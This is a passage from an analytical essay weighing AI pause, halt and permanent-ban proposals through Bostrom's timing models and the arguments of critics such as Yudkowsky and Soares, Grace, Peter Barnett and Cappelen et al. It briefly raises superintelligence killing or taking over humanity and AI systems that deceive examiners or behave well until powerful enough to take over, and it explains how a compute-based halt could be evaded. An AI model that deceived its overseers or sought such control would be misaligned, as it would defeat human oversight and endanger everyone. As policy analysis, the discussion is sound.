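Even an AI that made everyone infinitely rich overnight would raise the 4.9% figure to only 7.1%. Longer life matters so much because extinction and ordinary mortality are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units", so a lower chance of dying later can directly offset a higher chance of dying now. So anyone who expects AI to bring great wealth but little extra life has no good reason to accept a risk above a few percent, unless γ is close to 1.

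Caring more about the future does not necessarily make Jones's society more cautious. With a very low discount rate, infinite wealth and a halved death rate, it would accept an extinction risk of about 90%, because all future generations would live longer. If γ is 2, it would accept only about 3% without the longer lives. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people disagree, and that adopting their view could lower the risk that society would accept.

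### Why Bostrom favours a short pause late in development

The basic formula assumes that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it would improve fastest just after developers had built a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because researchers could then test the actual system and use it to help with their work. He thinks progress would slow soon afterward as the easy gains ran out.

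In one scenario, safety work reduces the risk by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years, and 2% a year after that. The first 1.3 years cut the risk nearly in half, while the next five years remove less than a quarter of what is left. The best pause is therefore 1.3 years whether the initial risk is 20% or 50%. If it is 80% or more, waiting 6.3 years is better.

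This can also be a reason to speed up beforehand. Suppose a capable system is five years away and safety improves by only 5% a year until then. Someone facing a 20% risk would do best to skip those five years, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this policy "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Bostrom assumes the early burst of safety progress, giving sensible reasons for it but no measurements. Researchers would also have to spend over a year studying a system capable of killing everyone, without letting it escape or be stolen. And if the burst depends on what they learned beforehand, skipping the earlier years of research would make it smaller.

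Safety tests would allow developers to decide when to launch based on evidence instead of fixing a date in advance. Bostrom models a developer who does not know whether the initial risk is 1%, 99% or something in between, and who runs a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. In the scenario above, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another scenario, it brings the launch forward by two years and slightly raises the risk. The developer is better off on average in both cases, but only if test results can change the decision.

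### How a pause could go wrong or become permanent

Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. His list of possible failures includes these:

- The pause comes too early, seems pointless, and makes people less willing to pause when it would help.
- Badly designed rules create paperwork without reducing the danger.
- Development moves to less careful companies, uncooperative countries, secret programmes or the military.
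- Calls for a pause fail and no disaster follows, which discredits the people who gave the warning.
- The campaign radicalises some supporters, or leads AI companies to close ranks against safety researchers.
- Governments notice how important AI is and race harder, or accuse one another of breaking an agreement.
- The pause causes a recession and makes people more hostile to one another.
- The world goes on facing dangers that better AI could have reduced.
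- Enforcement requires a powerful system of control that pushes society towards totalitarianism.
- Computing power and algorithms keep improving, so AI leaps ahead when the pause ends. In an extreme case, the pause lasts until people can run superintelligence on ordinary consumer hardware.
- A pause that began as a brief measure becomes permanent, either formally or through endless extensions.

A LessWrong commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that several items on this list describe a failed pause, and that a successful one would also stop work on chips and algorithms. This is a fair reply to the points about displacement and sudden leaps. But the commenter also wanted the pause to last until there was a global consensus to lift it, a condition that makes the last item more likely.

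Bostrom suggests two ways a pause could be extended forever. One is procrastination. Governments might hesitate each time a launch date arrived, like a swimmer who has decided to go into cold water but hesitates at the edge. The other could happen even if everyone acted consistently. If the people in charge are always healthy and not very old, each generation of leaders may find it in their own interest to wait a few more decades. By then, new leaders with the same reasons to wait will have replaced them.

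If safety improves as expected, the risk is lower after a year, and the formula that first gave a three-year wait then gives a two-year wait. Another commenter mistakenly thought it would give three years every time someone used it, and so lead to endless delay. Endless delay would have to come from disappointing safety progress or from the leaders' own incentives.

Competition would probably prevent it, Bostrom thinks, because somebody would eventually go ahead. He is more worried about a single dominant developer, or an international body with broad discretion over timing. His ranking of three kinds of pause follows the same logic:

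1. A leading developer slows down and uses up its lead on safety work. This is the least likely to become permanent, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up.
2. A government imposes a moratorium. This can last longer than it should, especially if it results from a mass movement that makes the whole idea of superintelligence shameful. A technical decision by officials is less likely to last too long.
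3. Countries agree on a worldwide prohibition. This is the most likely to become permanent, because tight enforcement would leave nowhere for development to continue.

The kind of pause least likely to become permanent is also the shortest. Bostrom says the leading developer is only a few months ahead, while many of his scenarios call for a pause of a year or more. A longer pause would probably require rivals to cooperate or governments to intervene, which would bring back some of the risk of permanence. He suggests that the United States and China could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres are idle.

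### Objections about consent and future generations

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström sharply criticises Bostrom's paper, although he counts Bostrom among the greatest influences on his thinking about AI. He calls the restriction to people now alive a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish reckless conclusions and then say they are only the results of a calculation. Häggström also objects that the models count people's wellbeing but largely leave out what they want, including what they want for future generations. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

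Jan Kulveit made a similar point in the LessWrong discussion, where he said the surgery analogy leaves out the patient's own preferences. Bostrom replied that a patient presumably makes the final decision, but an analysis of the risks can inform it. Likewise, one can ask what serves people's interests without settling who should choose. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it does not settle who may impose the risk. Unlike heart surgery, which risks only the patient's life, a launch would risk everyone's, including the lives of people who had refused. Requiring consent would also do harm. The default would be to wait, so a sick minority who wanted to take the risk would die because the majority was unwilling.

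Another commenter compared the person-affecting view to the outlook of a sociopath, and argued that earlier generations who followed it would have gambled humanity's survival on the slimmest hope of immortality. Bostrom answered that he does not consider the view correct on its own, but that it may deserve some weight in a more complex ethical position. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might exist in future millennia. They do, but this shows only that governments care less about future people, not that they would be indifferent to extinction.

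Even a small concern for future generations makes the recommended wait before launch much longer. One reader reworked the basic model for people who would give up 10% of their own life expectancy to make humanity's future safer. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait grew from eight months to eleven years. These people would still expect to live about 1,000 more years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%.

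Bostrom notes in a footnote that the probability of extinction in his models could also stand for the expected share of people a launch would kill. A reader pointed out that the simplest model would then equally favour a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and gave everyone else 1,400 years of life, which almost anyone would find monstrous. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. He added that such a launch would give a few people enormous gains and the rest nothing, and that some people object to unequal results even when everyone had the same chance.

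### Objections about life extension and other medicine

Several readers considered the 1,400-year figure arbitrary. Bostrom agreed that it was somewhat arbitrary and said he chose it to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. Under the formula, with a 50% initial risk and 10% yearly improvement, even an unlimited lifespan shortens the wait only from 9.4 years to 9.1. This contradicts one reader's claim that assuming a million or a billion years would make an immediate launch best in all but extreme cases. Assuming a much smaller gain has a larger effect. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the wait with a 20% initial risk would grow from eight months to nearly eleven years.

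Unequal access would also reduce the benefit. If only 1% of people received the 1,400-year treatment and everyone else kept their 40 years, average life expectancy would be about 54 years. The highest tolerable risk in the launch-or-never model would then fall from 97% to about 25%, and the other 99% of people would bear that risk without living any longer.

The most practical criticism is that medicine might extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom says that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, when the risk would be minimal. He also models a world in which the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 before any launch. In the scenario with the early burst of safety progress, this lengthens the best pause for a 50% initial risk from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a lower discount rate. A commenter complained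 that he never estimates how likely such medical breakthroughs are, although he models safety progress in great detail. Others asked why he ignored cryonics, which means preserving people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later.

Bostrom accepted that progress in cryonics or longevity research would justify a longer wait, but offered no probabilities. He pointed out that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics and that longevity research has been slow so far. AI short of superintelligence might speed up that research, which he gave as another reason to pause late instead of early. He added that even the person-affecting view would favour developing AI much more slowly if people could somehow become safe both as individuals and as a civilisation.

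## Third view: a halt would end, and extinction would not

People who hold the third view want governments to halt the development of superintelligence now, so that it is built later, if at all. Their main argument is that people could later lift a halt that proved mistaken, whereas a mistaken launch of superintelligence might leave no one alive, or no one with any say in what happens. In *Stop!*, a plea to AI developers, Geoff Ralston (2026) says he thinks people who had lost control to more intelligent machines would be as unlikely to win it back as chimpanzees are to take over from humans.

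The argument applies to humanity as a whole, not to each person. Someone who dies in the tenth year of a halt gains nothing when governments lift it in the eleventh, which is why Bostrom's calculations for people now alive often favour short waits. The third view therefore appeals mainly to people who care about future generations, or who think AI would probably kill them before it could cure them. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%.

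### What it is worth to keep the choice open

A halt has option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose launching superintelligence is equally likely to carry a 50% or a 1% risk of killing everyone, and a halt would let researchers find out which. If a good outcome is worth 1, a permanently restricted world 0.6, and extinction 0, launching now is worth 0.745. Waiting is worth 0.795, because people would launch if the risk turned out to be 1% and keep the restriction if it turned out to be 50%. In this example, the halt is worthwhile even though it doesn't make AI safer.

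That advantage disappears if there is more than about a 26% chance that governments would keep the halt after learning that the risk was only 1%. It therefore depends on later people being fairly likely to lift the halt when they should, not just able to, and the argument about recovery doesn't by itself show that they would be likely to.

### How Yudkowsky and Soares expect a ban to end

Yudkowsky and Soares, the best-known supporters of a ban, argue in *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* that it can't and shouldn't. They expect that researchers will eventually find much more efficient ways of building AI, or that some rogue group will get around the ban. They think even studying today's language models could be a risk, because researchers would learn enough to build more efficient systems long before they learned enough to make those systems safe.

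They guess that keeping humanity at its present level of ability forever would require draconian control over what people think and do. They would oppose a permanent halt even without such control, because they want humanity's descendants to explore the stars and become whatever they wish.

Their preferred way out is to use the time to make people more intelligent through biotechnology. They think today's scientists rely too heavily on trial and error for a problem that humanity must solve on the first attempt. They want researchers so capable that they would never predict an engineering project would finish on time and within budget when it wouldn't, or commit to a false theory because everyone around them believed it.

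This plan would be slow, because a child born with enhanced intelligence would need more than twenty years to become a researcher, although methods that worked on adults would be faster. Governments would also have to decide when the researchers were intelligent enough, and there is no obvious test for that. Enhanced researchers would also be better at building forbidden AI, so the ban would become harder to enforce as the plan began to work. Yudkowsky and Soares call it the best plan they can think of that "maybe has a chance of working".

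If the plan failed, they would still expect the ban to end, because somebody would eventually break it. But they think that person would probably build a superintelligence that killed everyone. They therefore have less reason than Bostrom to fear permanent stagnation, and more reason to fear a ban that ends too early.

A shorter route appears in Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. The pause could end in two ways:

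- Researchers learn with high confidence how to build dangerous systems safely, which Lifland thinks will take many years.
- Negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, in which case American developers resume as slowly as they can without losing.

The second exit makes an American pause much less likely to become permanent, since a determined rival could end the pause. That exit would disappear if the negotiations succeeded, and the resulting agreement could last for a very long time.

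Lifland is replying to Amodei, who considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great and that developers can make it safe. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He prefers milder measures, such as a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates this would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, far less than a supporter of the third view thinks safety work needs.

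### Why AI might be an exception

In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity regulates technology far too much. They believe the US Food and Drug Administration causes far more deaths by delaying good drugs than it prevents by blocking dangerous ones. They partly blame zoning laws for high housing prices, and think regulation essentially destroyed the American nuclear power industry. They also object to licensing exams for hair stylists.

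They make an exception for AI because they think superintelligence would kill everyone. An overcautious drug regulator causes deaths, but the survivors can change the rules. They find it tragic and absurd that people might block new technology in medicine, housing and energy but fail to block one that would kill them all.

The ban Yudkowsky and Soares propose is fairly narrow. People could keep using today's chatbots, and work on self-driving cars could continue. The ban would also allow medical AI under adequate oversight, as long as it avoided "dangerous generality". How much else could continue would depend on how well inspectors could check that nobody was using AI chips to develop more capable systems. If the ban seemed to slow progress too much, Yudkowsky and Soares would speed it up elsewhere by building more nuclear power stations and letting biochemists do more experiments.

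Their complaints about regulation also give their opponents some of their best evidence. If officials essentially destroyed a useful nuclear industry, similar officials might keep AI banned long after researchers had made it safe. A narrow ban limits the damage from this mistake but doesn't make the mistake less likely, and might make it more likely, because people who still had chatbots and new medicines would have less reason to demand that the ban end.

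### Would later generations lift a halt?

Grace thinks stopping dangerous AI soon is far more important than avoiding stopping AI too much. She calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" compared with those of underregulation, and adds that badly designed regulation will very often just slow AI down by accident, which she considers the same minor harm. On the impersonal view, she is right about delays of a few decades but wrong about a permanent halt, so her argument depends on her other claim that a halt probably wouldn't last for an extremely long time. On the person-affecting view, a thirty-year delay is not a minuscule harm even if the halt ends on schedule.

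She expects a restart partly because "forever is a long time". If governments have a 10% chance of lifting a halt in each decade, the chance that it is still in force is about 35% after one century and 0.5% after five. But this argument holds only if the chance per decade stays reasonably high. If it starts at 10% and halves each decade as people grow used to the halt, there is about an 81% chance that governments will never lift it, because the later decades add almost nothing to the chance of a restart.

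It is hard to know whether the chance of a restart would rise or fall over time. Matthew Barnett's worries about accumulated computing power and growing comfort with stasis suggest that it would fall, but safety research would advance and computing would become cheaper, which could raise it. The pressure to restart seems more likely to grow than to fade during the first few decades, when many people would still remember the AI boom, but nobody can say what would happen over several centuries.

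Grace complains that people who fear a permanent halt trust today's society more than later ones. This is a serious objection to launching now, because a launch makes the decision for everyone who comes later, while a halt leaves it to people who will probably know more about AI.

However, the halt would also shape those later people. They might grow up learning that superintelligence was unthinkable, and their governments would have agencies whose staff depended on the ban for their jobs. The people with the most to gain from an early restart would already have died. The disagreement is also partly about values. If a free and well-informed society decided never to build superintelligence, someone who trusts later generations could accept that decision, even if it counted as a catastrophe under Ord's definition.

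Four years earlier, Grace (2022) had emphasised in *Let's think about slowing down AI* how easily societies neglect valuable technology. She challenged the assumption that economic incentives make AI progress unstoppable, concluding that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people commonly think. She pointed out that Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. She also wrote that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills 500,000 people a year.

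These examples make a halt look easier to start and harder to end. They don't quite contradict her later view, since someone eventually developed penicillin and regulators eventually allowed the vaccine trials. The incentives may be weak over decades but strong over centuries. That would prevent permanent stagnation, but a halt of thirty years or more would be unsurprising.

Grace also criticised the habit of treating any nonzero force as unlimited, such as assuming that delaying AI is pointless unless the delay can last forever. Her criticism applies equally to the fear that a halt would be permanent. Some pressure to extend a halt is almost certain, but this alone doesn't mean that the halt would never end.

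### How governments could lose the ability to stop AI

The argument so far assumes that governments can wait and impose a halt whenever they need one. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (not Matthew Barnett) argues that they may lose this ability. He starts from a plan in which governments ban training runs above a certain amount of computing, put large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that would make the limit easier to evade. He then describes four groups of developments that could defeat the plan.

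Some of the reasons to expect a halt to end concern hardware. Most AI computing power is now in relatively few large data centres, and a small number of factories make nearly all the best chips. But smuggling or ordinary sales to many small buyers could spread the chips to places where inspectors can't find them. Governments that expected a ban might also secretly stockpile chips.

Better training methods could make a limit on computing ineffective even if inspectors found most of the chips. Peter Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A system that takes 10,000 chips to train today would need only ten after a little over six years at the slower rate, or after less than two years at the faster one. Developers might also learn to divide a large training run among many small sites.

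Creating a catastrophically dangerous model would cause a more immediate problem. Training a frontier model may require 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on only a few. Its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, might take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A government that deleted every copy would have no way to prove it to its rivals. Peter Barnett's definition of a dangerous model includes one that could greatly speed up the development of others, so this problem could arise well before superintelligence.

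The remaining group is political. Businesses and the public might come to depend on continued AI progress, and AI companies might become powerful enough to block restrictions. The United States and China might refuse to let each other's inspectors in, or go to war. Peter Barnett rates how hard each development would be to reverse:

| How hard to reverse | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient algorithms; new approaches to AI; the creation or release of dangerous models; the release of AI that can run autonomously |
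| Difficult | Untracked chips; more widespread chip production; training across many sites; failed limits on research; dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Ways to evade chip monitoring; company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

He sees no clear point of no return, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before training what a new model will be able to do. He therefore recommends that governments act early with measures short of a halt, such as tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing ways to monitor how people use chips, and sharing information with China.

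These mechanisms are a problem for Bostrom's plan to move quickly and pause just before the launch. MichaelDickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, thinks an immediate pause would be hard to achieve, but easier than one that starts when AI reaches human level. Peter Barnett's analysis suggests the later pause would be harder because AI systems might by then do much of the research themselves, so limits on human researchers would achieve far less. The models that pause is supposed to contain would also already exist.

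Better enforcement makes a halt safer but also makes permanent stagnation more likely. If knowledge of better algorithms is almost impossible to erase, a halt would be easier to end and harder to maintain. But a government that tracked every chip, kept chip production in a few hands and regularly interviewed AI researchers would have closed most of the routes by which a halt might break down, so the halt would end mainly when officials decided to end it.

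### Stigma and lost expertise

Some supporters of a halt hope to make dangerous AI research shameful, and that stigma could outlast the reasons for it. In her 2022 essay, Grace listed stigma among the possible ways to slow AI. She also observed that some social norms survive even when very few people agree with the reasons for them, because people who fail to defend the norm risk being publicly shamed too. A taboo on superintelligence could persist in the same way, with researchers privately believing that the technology had become safe but saying nothing for fear of one another.

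A taboo would probably be weaker under the narrow ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose. People who used chatbots and medical AI every day would find it harder to see all AI research as wicked, and companies that sold these products would have money to lobby for a restart. A broad ban that removed AI from ordinary life would leave much less support for bringing it back.

AI developers could pause briefly without losing much expertise. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a leading company stop its work on new capabilities and move the staff to safety research and products instead of firing them. The company would resume training if other developers did not pause too. Most of the researchers would still work there on closely related problems.

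After a thirty-year halt, many AI researchers would have retired. Their successors would still have the published research, and probably the old models, but they would have to relearn some of the practical skill of running very large training projects. That might take several years, which would delay a restart but not prevent one. Wolajacy's fear that nobody would restart AI after a pause is therefore more plausible if investors are unwilling to return than if researchers have forgotten how to do the work.

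### A safety standard that nobody can meet

Matthew Barnett's argument about proof is the most difficult test of this view. A law that demanded proof of safety could block AI even if everyone wanted to restart development and knew how.

One reader of *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* replied that a pause of several decades would be worthwhile even if it gave only a 20% chance of becoming 80% sure that AI was safe. Whether this is right depends on what happens in the other 80% of cases. If the law then forbids a launch, the pause leads to a successful launch only 16% of the time (20% × 80%). Assuming a permanently restricted world is worth nothing, the pause is then better than launching now only if an immediate launch is more than 84% likely to kill everyone. If governments can still launch at the original level of risk after the research fails, that threshold falls to 20%.

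Another commenter argued that a pause does not have to stop all AI development. If experts concluded that particular kinds of AI were safe in particular situations, governments could allow those and keep restricting the rest. The commenter compared this to banning nuclear weapons tests while allowing laboratory research for nuclear power, and said it would be foolish not to build a stop button while there was still time. Matthew Barnett replied that he would not object to permanent rules against dangerous AI if people knew how to write them, but that a moratorium normally means building nothing until it ends. He expects safety research to happen as more capable systems are developed, so he would rather discuss how much money goes to each.

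Approving one kind of AI at a time would prevent an all-or-nothing halt, and many useful systems could pass. But the commenter also wanted restrictions to remain forever on any system that was not "pretty rigorously provably safe". For superintelligence, which matters most here, this is close to the demand for proof that worried Matthew Barnett. Grace accepted in 2022 that waiting for strong confidence in safety might permanently end work on some systems, if they were intrinsically unsafe. That would be the right result for those systems, but regulators might be unable to tell them apart from safe ones. Carlsmith similarly treats making AI safer and measuring its risks as separate tasks, and a halt could last indefinitely if researchers managed only the first.

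Other supporters of a halt ask for less than proof. Ralston wants clear evidence of safety, and Lifland wants high confidence. *What happens after we stop AI* compares a halt to dealing with a kitchen fire. The cook puts the fire out, checks that nothing is still smouldering, assesses the damage, finds out why it started, and then decides whether to turn the burner on again. The cook doesn't need proof that there will never be another fire. But a cook can recover from a second small fire, while humanity might not recover from a superintelligence that had deceived its examiners.

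Under a better standard, based on the same logic as the timing models, regulators would allow a launch once another year of safety work was expected to remove less risk than another year of delay would add. Developers could meet this standard without proving that a system was safe, and slow progress in safety research would bring the launch date closer instead of postponing it forever. But if research stalled, the standard could permit a launch while the risk was still high. Many supporters of the third view would refuse to launch in that case, so the halt they support might never end.

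## Fourth view: never building superintelligence would be acceptable

Supporters of the fourth view would accept a halt that never ended, which most supporters of the third view would regret. Some doubt that anyone can keep superintelligence safe for long, so they consider a permanent ban necessary for survival. Some think humanity could reasonably choose to give up certain technologies. Others believe a future without superintelligence would lack little that matters morally.

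### A permanent ban as a way to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity could survive AI over the next few thousand years:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
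- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne treat a permanent ban as one of four routes to human survival, any one of which would be enough, and they find serious problems with all four. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, a reply in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, read the three philosophers' paper as making the stronger claim that humanity may need a permanent ban to survive. In their answer to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that their objections to alignment do not prove it will fail.

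Their estimates of the danger also allow for survival without a ban. Each estimate multiplies the chances that each route fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. In one example, technical barriers have a 10% chance of success, a ban 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40%. The chance of destruction is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%. Without the possibility of a ban, it would be 27%. In another example, where a ban is the most promising route, the chance of destruction is 48%, and ruling out a ban raises it to 68%.

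Sterri and Skjelbred's reading still has some basis, because the paper gives reasons to doubt that safety could last. Researchers who had made one generation of AI safe would be tempted to build a more powerful one, and each new generation could bring another period of danger. Even a 2% risk per century would leave only about a 55% chance of surviving 3,000 years. If the danger would keep returning, a halt of a few decades would only postpone it. But a ban would have to last just as long, and if it had a 2% chance of breaking down each century, its chance of lasting 3,000 years would also be about 55%.

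The paper considers bans of widely varying scope. The narrowest would allow roughly today's systems and forbid anything more general, though the line would be hard to draw. A broader one would forbid all machine learning. The broadest would forbid artificial computation, for example by outlawing programming languages, and would come close to causing permanent stagnation by itself. The philosophers would still count that as survival, because they define failure as extinction, near-extinction or the loss of human autonomy. Their paper therefore supports the view that a permanent ban could keep humanity alive, but it hardly discusses whether the resulting losses would be acceptable.

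Cappelen and colleagues come closer to endorsing a ban in their reply to another critic, Kate Vredenburgh. She discusses the precautionary principle, under which decision-makers should avoid policies that are sufficiently likely to cause very serious harm, and points out that no single year of AI development might look dangerous enough to trigger it. They reply that each year makes further development more likely, as society comes to depend on AI, and that the growing risk must eventually cross the principle's threshold. They conclude that the principle, ideally applied, would require a ban at some point. This is a reason to begin a ban, but it doesn't settle when the ban should end. Someone who considers permanent stagnation a very serious harm could also use the principle against the ban.

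### Who would demand the ban

The published dispute is mostly about how to win support for a ban. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest "accident leveraging", using an AI accident or near miss to persuade the public and governments to act. Sterri and Skjelbred object that companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, and that a huge one might come too late. They add that there might be no warning if dangerous systems behaved well until they were powerful enough to take over. They also doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely to win support.

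Sterri and Skjelbred argue that if AI replaced workers quickly enough, labour movements in many countries might unite to demand a ban on frontier research, whereas slow automation would give workers time to find other jobs and governments time to offer concessions. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that people worried about extinction might support faster automation in the short run and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income. They admit that the strategy is ethically dubious and might defeat itself if the public learned of it.

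Cappelen and colleagues reply that they never proposed causing accidents. They know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation in a whole field, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol under a law inspired by such worries. American workers also have little influence over Chinese policy, and giving up AI would be harder for an economy that had already automated.

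A ban won this way would be unusually hard to lift. Safe AI can replace a worker as easily as dangerous AI can, so solving the safety problem would not satisfy the people who had demanded the ban. Sterri and Skjelbred themselves hope it can end one day. They count temporary moratoriums as bans, and say that reliable alignment or control would be much better than a blanket ban.

### Giving up dangerous technologies by choice

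Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, made a broader proposal in his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. According to Dixon in *Manifest Technology*, Joy wanted a wide public debate about these technologies and raised the possibility of voluntary relinquishment, which means choosing to stop research and progress in these areas.

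Relinquishment differs from a safety moratorium because it needs no plan for starting again. People could decide that a technology's benefits aren't worth the danger and live without it. By Ord's definition, the result might still be an existential catastrophe, even if everyone chose it freely. Joy's defenders can reply that this definition gives too little weight to people's right to decide their own future.

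Giving up all three technologies would bring civilisation much closer to permanent stagnation than a ban on superintelligence would. It would deprive people of many future medicines, for instance. But it might make engineered pandemics less likely, whereas a ban limited to AI would leave most of that danger in place.

In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied that these developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better response. If he was right that they were inevitable, relinquishment would fail, but permanent stagnation would also be impossible. An opponent of relinquishment can argue that a ban couldn't last or that it would deprive humanity of its future forever, but these objections contradict each other.

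### Is technological maturity the right goal?

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) reject technological maturity as the measure of humanity's potential. They argue that this measure depends on a combination of uncommon beliefs: that humans should explore posthuman ways of living, that a world with more happy lives is better, and that the interests of the far future can outweigh those of people alive today. Someone who cares more about virtue, freedom or equality has much less reason to judge a civilisation by its economic productivity and control over nature.

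Cremer and Kemp give the example of a society that lives sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Under Bostrom's classification, both this and a nuclear war that soon kills everyone are existential catastrophes. They think many people would find it strange to treat the two as morally equivalent. Bostrom can answer that outcomes in the same category need not be equally bad. But he rates stagnation as comparable in seriousness to extinction, and the example makes that hard to believe for anyone who does not already share his view of what the future is for.

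The philosopher Émile P. Torres, another critic, made a related argument in the essay *Against Longtermism* (2021). People will need advanced technology to escape an overheating Earth in about a billion years, but Torres thinks such technology is far more likely to destroy humanity before then than to save it.

Ord's definition refers only to humanity's potential and doesn't mention technological maturity. He wants humanity to reduce existential risk first and then take its time deciding what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that people can't identify threats to their potential until they have some idea of what it is. This is a fair objection to calling a permanent ban a catastrophe in advance, but it also counts against calling the ban harmless, since people might decide after reflection that they want superintelligence.

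Cremer and Kemp also argue that the beliefs behind technological maturity are unrepresentative. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% were men. These figures are weak evidence about what the world's population wants. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist ideas, and that an unpopular view can be true. Their argument bears more on who should decide humanity's future than on what makes a future good.

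Someone who is content with a permanently restricted world gives it a high value of *s* in the break-even formula from the first view. If AI would still carry a 10% risk of destroying humanity after a temporary halt, a permanent halt is no worse than a temporary one as long as *s* is at least 0.9. If research cut that risk to 1%, *s* would have to be at least 0.99. So a person who thinks life without superintelligence would be very good, but not quite as good as life with it, could accept a permanent ban today and oppose one after enough progress in safety.

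### What people who never exist could lose

On a person-affecting view, the trillions of people who might have lived in other galaxies lose nothing if they never exist. Cremer and Kemp cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that extinction is wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, not because later people would never exist. By the same reasoning, the absence of those people is no loss if humanity survives but stays on one planet.

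A permanent ban on superintelligence would change what jobs people had, where they lived and when they had children. After a few generations, almost no one alive would have existed without the ban. On a strict person-affecting view, the ban could not have made these people worse off, even if they died of diseases that superintelligence would have cured. Parfit called this the non-identity problem, and many philosophers treat it as a reason to doubt the person-affecting view.

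In Bostrom's simplest model, a permanent ban would be nearly as bad as extinction for people now alive. Extinction today would deprive the average person of the 1,400 years of life that a successful launch would bring, and a permanent ban would deprive them of 1,360 of those years. The person-affecting view, which gives no weight to future people, therefore supports the fourth view only in combination with something else, such as a high risk from AI or doubt that superintelligence would lengthen lives so much.

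Defenders of the impersonal view reply that even a tiny value per life adds up because the future is so large. Cremer and Kemp report an estimate of 10^58 future lives if humanity spreads through space and runs happy simulated minds. If each simulated life were worth only a trillionth of an ordinary one, that future would still be worth 10^46 ordinary lives, far more than Earth alone could support. This reply is powerful, but only against people who give simulated lives at least a little weight.

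People who are unsure which view is right might weigh each moral theory by its probability and by how much is at stake if it is true. Even a 1% chance that the impersonal view is correct can then decide the matter. Cremer and Kemp object that these methods tend to let total utilitarianism outweigh every other theory once the imagined population is large enough. Their objection is a good reason to distrust the calculation, but not to assume that the impersonal view has no chance of being correct.

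Another reply is that present technology may look sufficient to a healthy person in a rich country, but not to somebody with dementia. But better distribution of existing medicine and wealth would relieve much of the world's suffering, and research without superintelligence would probably relieve more. The reply is therefore much stronger against Joy's broad relinquishment than against a ban on superintelligence that allowed medical research and narrow AI.

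### Choosing for later generations

A permanent ban would let one generation decide for all later ones. This objection is especially serious if the people deciding have selfish motives, like the leaders Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine, who ban AI because it threatens their own authority. Even a fair worldwide vote would exclude everyone not yet born.

But building superintelligence would also decide for later generations. Even a successful launch would commit them to a world that one generation, or perhaps one company, had chosen. Cremer and Kemp ask who the "we" is when Ord writes that "we" could steer humanity to safety, and the same question applies to whoever launches a superintelligence.

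Supporters of building superintelligence can argue that a safe one would give future generations more choices than any ban could, including the choice to live simply. That is true if the launch goes well, but future generations cannot consent to the risk that it goes badly. A ban leaves them more say as long as they can repeal it. It loses this advantage if its founders make repeal impossible, or if people grow up unable to imagine wanting repeal.

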